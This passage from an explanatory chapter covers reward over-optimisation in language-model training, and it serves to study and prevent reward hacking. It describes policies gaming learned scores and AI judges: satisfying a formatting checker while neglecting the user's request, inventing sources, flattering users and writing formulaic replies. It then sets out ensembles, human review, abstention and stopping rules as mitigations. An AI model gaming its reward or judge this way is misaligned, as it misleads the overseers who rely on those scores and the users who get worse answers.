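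In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing the final gold score. A single value model needed a weight of 0.2, which did noticeably reduce the gold score. This is the most useful practical result because it means an ensemble lets the policy move further before the learned score becomes unreliable.

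The five models had the same data and the same pretrained language model, and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether these differences give enough variety. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. At each size, the 25 value models for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out data.

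Two value models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 drafts more than half the time, both on summaries and on helpfulness. When one value model chose a reply, others from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, so an ensemble made by fine-tuning one language model five times gives less protection than it appears to. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times.

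Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their tasks, and found that the models in even these more varied ensembles shared faults. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic layout. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than other rules, including the plain mean, unlike Coste and colleagues, who used simulated labels. The choice of rule probably matters less than having models that make different mistakes.

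Developers can reduce the computing resources that several value models need by having them share most of their parameters. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), giving each model its own small set of trainable adapters protects better against wrong scores than giving each one only its own output layer. Developers can also average the parameters of several value models into one model, so that scoring takes no more computation than with a single model. But an averaged model gives only one score, so developers can no longer measure how much the models disagree.

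#### Pessimism when choosing among drafts

The only way to make best-of-n more cautious is to lower n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can be as good as any method if n is well chosen and the reference policy covers good replies well enough, but that performance can fall once n gets too large.

One alternative applies a chi-squared penalty without training. Under this penalty, a reply's probability grows in proportion to how far its score is above a cut-off, rather than exponentially with the score as it does under a KL penalty, so an extreme score has much less influence. The system draws drafts and accepts each one with a probability chosen to produce this distribution. Extra drafts bring the result closer to the intended distribution without making the selection more extreme.

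On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n first improved accuracy and then reduced it as n grew, even though the learned score kept rising. The pessimistic method levelled off instead. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the method can't recover information the score doesn't contain. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any way of choosing among drafts must fall short of a good policy by at least

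¼ × √(C × average squared error)

C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the good policy from the reference policy. If the good policy always writes a reply that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, C is 100. With a typical scoring error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be at least 0.25, no matter how many drafts the system chooses from.

### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own replies

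To reduce the scoring error itself, developers can have people compare the replies the policy now writes, add those comparisons to the old ones, and refit the value model. In the earlier example of a rare bad reply that scores too high, only about two in 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy contain both the good and the bad reply. After optimisation with τ = 0.1, about 83 pairs in 1,000 do, which makes the mistake easy to find.

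Developers should do this before the policy has almost stopped writing the good reply, or the pairs will become uninformative again. They also need to keep the old comparisons, because a value model fitted only to recent replies could give high scores to the earlier bad ones, and the policy could then return to them.

Reflection AI calls human judgements its main defence against Goodhart's law. Every two weeks, it collected labels on 200 to 300 prompts, with replies from its latest models and from comparable outside models. Five people judged each pair of replies. It then adjusted the instructions for its evaluation judge until the judge's verdicts matched people's more closely.

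The company's first recipe for conversational training collapsed, its second levelled off early, and its third produced ratings that rose throughout training. This is encouraging, but the company also switched to stronger judges, changed the replies used as anchors and fixed particular exploits between versions, so the results don't show how much the fresh labels contributed.

For each pair, the company averaged the scores of the three raters who agreed most and treated the result as correct. This reduces careless errors but also discards the two most unusual opinions, which may be the most useful for a harmony model.

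New labels also can't correct a bias that the raters share. If people prefer flattery, having them label outputs from a more flattering policy will confirm the score's mistake. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other over several rounds and end up with the same blind spots.

### Value models that adapt during training

Collecting human labels after every update would be far too slow. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that adapts the value model at every training step without new human labels.

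An ordinary value model sees only the text. R2M also reads the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes the prompt and reply. At each step:

1. The policy writes several replies to each prompt, and R2M scores them using the text and the hidden states.
2. The training algorithm updates the policy.
3. R2M takes the replies with the highest and lowest scores and treats them as the winner and loser of a comparison.
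4. It updates its output layer and the part that reads the hidden states, leaving the rest of the value model fixed.

Another term in the loss widens the gaps between scores when replies to the same prompt have become too similar to tell apart. The method adds little compute to training because most of the value model stays fixed.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had a length-corrected win rate of 28.4% after ordinary training and 34.5% with R2M. Updating only the output layer in the same way gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information. The value model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also improved, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

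These gains are substantial, but the method uses no new human judgement. Suppose the value model mistakenly scores the reply with the invented study highest and the honest one lowest. Step 3 then labels the invented study as the winner, and step 4 tends to increase its lead. The method can sharpen a ranking that is mostly right, but it can also reinforce a mistake. The held-out comparisons came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they are a poor test of unfamiliar cases. R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy, so a developer using it has a greater need for outside checks.

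### Written principles and judges

A comparison doesn't record why the rater chose a reply, so a value model can learn the wrong reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask what this means, and the rater preferred the longer, more detailed one. The rater wrote in notes that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and that asking the user to rephrase "in English" was dismissive. A model trained only on the choice could learn to favor detail instead.

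Bell and colleagues use such notes to write principles for an AI system. A language model rewrites each person's reasons as general principles, groups similar ones, and summarises each group. The researchers then keep the principles that best predict people's choices. They add others from the survey that PRISM's participants answered before talking to chatbots. The survey is important because comparisons rarely reveal a principle that both replies already follow. For example, people seldom mention privacy when choosing between two replies that respect it.

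Survey participants preferred the resulting set of principles to one that a language model inferred from choices alone. Models trained to follow the two sets scored about the same on benchmarks, though the first put more emphasis on ethics and safety. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people find the principles acceptable than that the principles make a system behave much better. It also didn't test whether written principles are harder to exploit than a learned score.

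During training, developers give the principles to a generative judge, which assesses each reply against them. A rubric is a more specific list for a particular task. The judge can also output an explanation of its verdict, so people can check whether it detected the invented study. The verdict can still be wrong, and the explanation may not give the real reason for a high score.

#### Are judges harder to exploit?

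Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge replaces human values with another model's approximation of them. The policy can then learn to exploit the judge, much as it would exploit a classic value model. The best recent evidence on how often this happens comes from Reflection AI and is mixed.

The company's judges had exploitable weaknesses, such as inferring confidence from a reply's wording. But when the company replaced the judges with a program that checked whether replies followed formatting instructions, the policy produced replies that passed the check but neglected the user's request. The company then required each reply to pass both the program and a judge.

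For prompts with many requirements, one approach used about 22 rubric items on average and rewarded a reply only if it met every one. This worked better than averaging the items. With an average, a reply that meets 21 of 22 requirements scores 0.95, even if the one it misses is the most important, whereas the all-or-nothing rule gives it zero. But the judge's errors add up under this rule. If the judge assesses each item correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect reply passes all 22 only 64% of the time.

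The third recipe improved steadily, which shows that a policy can train against a strong judge for a whole run without the collapse seen in the first recipe. Another AI judge rated the policy, but human raters confirmed the final result against one rival. This supports using strong judges that compare replies with a good anchor, and repairing those judges when developers find an exploit. It doesn't show that judges in general are safer than classic value models, because no experiment compared the two with the same training and human labels.

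### Abstaining and asking a person

Developers can keep the system from using a score when it is uncertain. With an ensemble, they can set a limit on disagreement between the models and send replies above it to a person. In the first table of scores, the standard deviation is 0.08 for reply B and 1.14 for reply C, so a limit of 0.5 would send C for review. In the second table, C's standard deviation is only 0.16, so the invented study gets through. Human review is therefore most useful for unfamiliar replies that the models disagree about, and developers still need to check a random sample of the rest.

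The policy can also learn to abstain. Reflection AI gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a factual question, 0.5 for abstaining, and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy has more than a 50% chance of being right. A developer who wanted it to answer only when that chance was at least 80% could set the reward for abstaining to 0.8.

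The policy rarely abstained at first, so the company had to teach it with examples, two thirds of which were abstentions. Training then reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. It also reduced how often longer reasoning turned an abstention into a wrong answer. Among test questions on which the model abstained after brief reasoning, the share it answered wrongly after longer reasoning fell from 41% to 12%.

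These questions had answers that the company could verify. The son's question about his father has no agreed answer, so developers would have to decide how much disagreement among people should lead the chatbot to abstain. If it abstained whenever people disagreed, it would be useless for moral advice. The chatbot could instead set out the considerations on each side and let the son decide, or suggest talking to someone who knows his father.

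### What to watch during training

The clearest warning that a learned score is wrong is that it keeps rising while people's ratings level off or fall. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also need cheaper signs they can check more often.

Disagreement among value models is one sign that the score may be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of value models rank the same policy's summaries at intervals during training, and found that the rankings grew less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Developers can keep a few value models out of the reward and use them only for this check. Models from a different pretraining run are best, because value models built on the same pretrained language model may overrate the same replies.

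Developers can also count particular behaviours, such as unnecessary follow-up questions, invented sources or agreement with a user's mistake. Reflection AI predicts which ones will spread before training begins. In its formula, the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of replies that show the behaviour, and g is the number of standard deviations by which their average reward exceeds that of the alternatives. If g is positive, the behaviour spreads. A behaviour that appears in 2% of replies initially gains log-odds about 13 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them, so a growing fault can look harmless for a long time.

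The company estimated π and g from a few dozen groups of replies and fitted one constant to a single training run. The formula then correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. Developers can use this method to find a bad reward with little compute before training on it. But they have to know which behaviour to count, and a sample of a few hundred replies will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

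Developers should read the replies with the highest scores and those whose scores have risen most since the last check. A sudden increase in reply length, or many replies with nearly the maximum score, is a good reason to look more closely.

#### A stopping rule

Developers can't independently check the score with anything they used to fit or adjust it. Before training starts, they should set aside some prompts and raters, and never use the resulting judgements to train the value model, write or revise the judge's instructions, or set the weights on different rewards.

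At regular intervals, the policy and the reference policy each answer the same 400 reserved prompts. Raters choose the better reply without knowing which system wrote it. Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | KL divergence (nats) | Learned score | Human win rate against the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.3 | 64% |
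| 3 | 9 | 1.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 14 | 2.1 | 61% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.4 | 55% |

With 400 independent judgements at each checkpoint, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 7 points. The drop at checkpoint 4 could be chance, but the 10-point drop at checkpoint 5 probably isn't. A reasonable rule is to stop training when the win rate falls below its best so far by more than the margin of error, or when it fails to improve at two checkpoints in a row while the learned score keeps rising. Here both conditions are first met at checkpoint 5.

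Developers then go back to the earliest checkpoint within the margin of the best, which is checkpoint 2. It is almost as good as checkpoint 3 and much closer to the reference policy, so rare faults have had less opportunity to spread. They should test it again on new prompts, because choosing among several noisy results tends to favour a lucky one.

The raters who make these judgements need better conditions than those who supplied the training data. If hurried raters taught the value model to reward answers that cite invented studies, equally hurried raters will approve of those answers in the test. The reserved raters should have time to check sources and should see what an agent did as well as what it reported. Some of them should judge replies to other people's questions, because raters judging replies to their own may favour flattery, as users seem to have done in OpenAI's A/B tests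 of the GPT-4o update.

An average win rate can also hide harm to a minority. In the block of flats, suppose 60% of residents can use the stairs, and they prefer the new policy's proposals 75% of the time, while the other residents prefer them only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 61%, which looks like progress. For a harmony model, developers should apply the rule to each group separately and stop when any group's win rate falls by more than that group's margin. This requires many more judgements from small groups than their share of the population would suggest.
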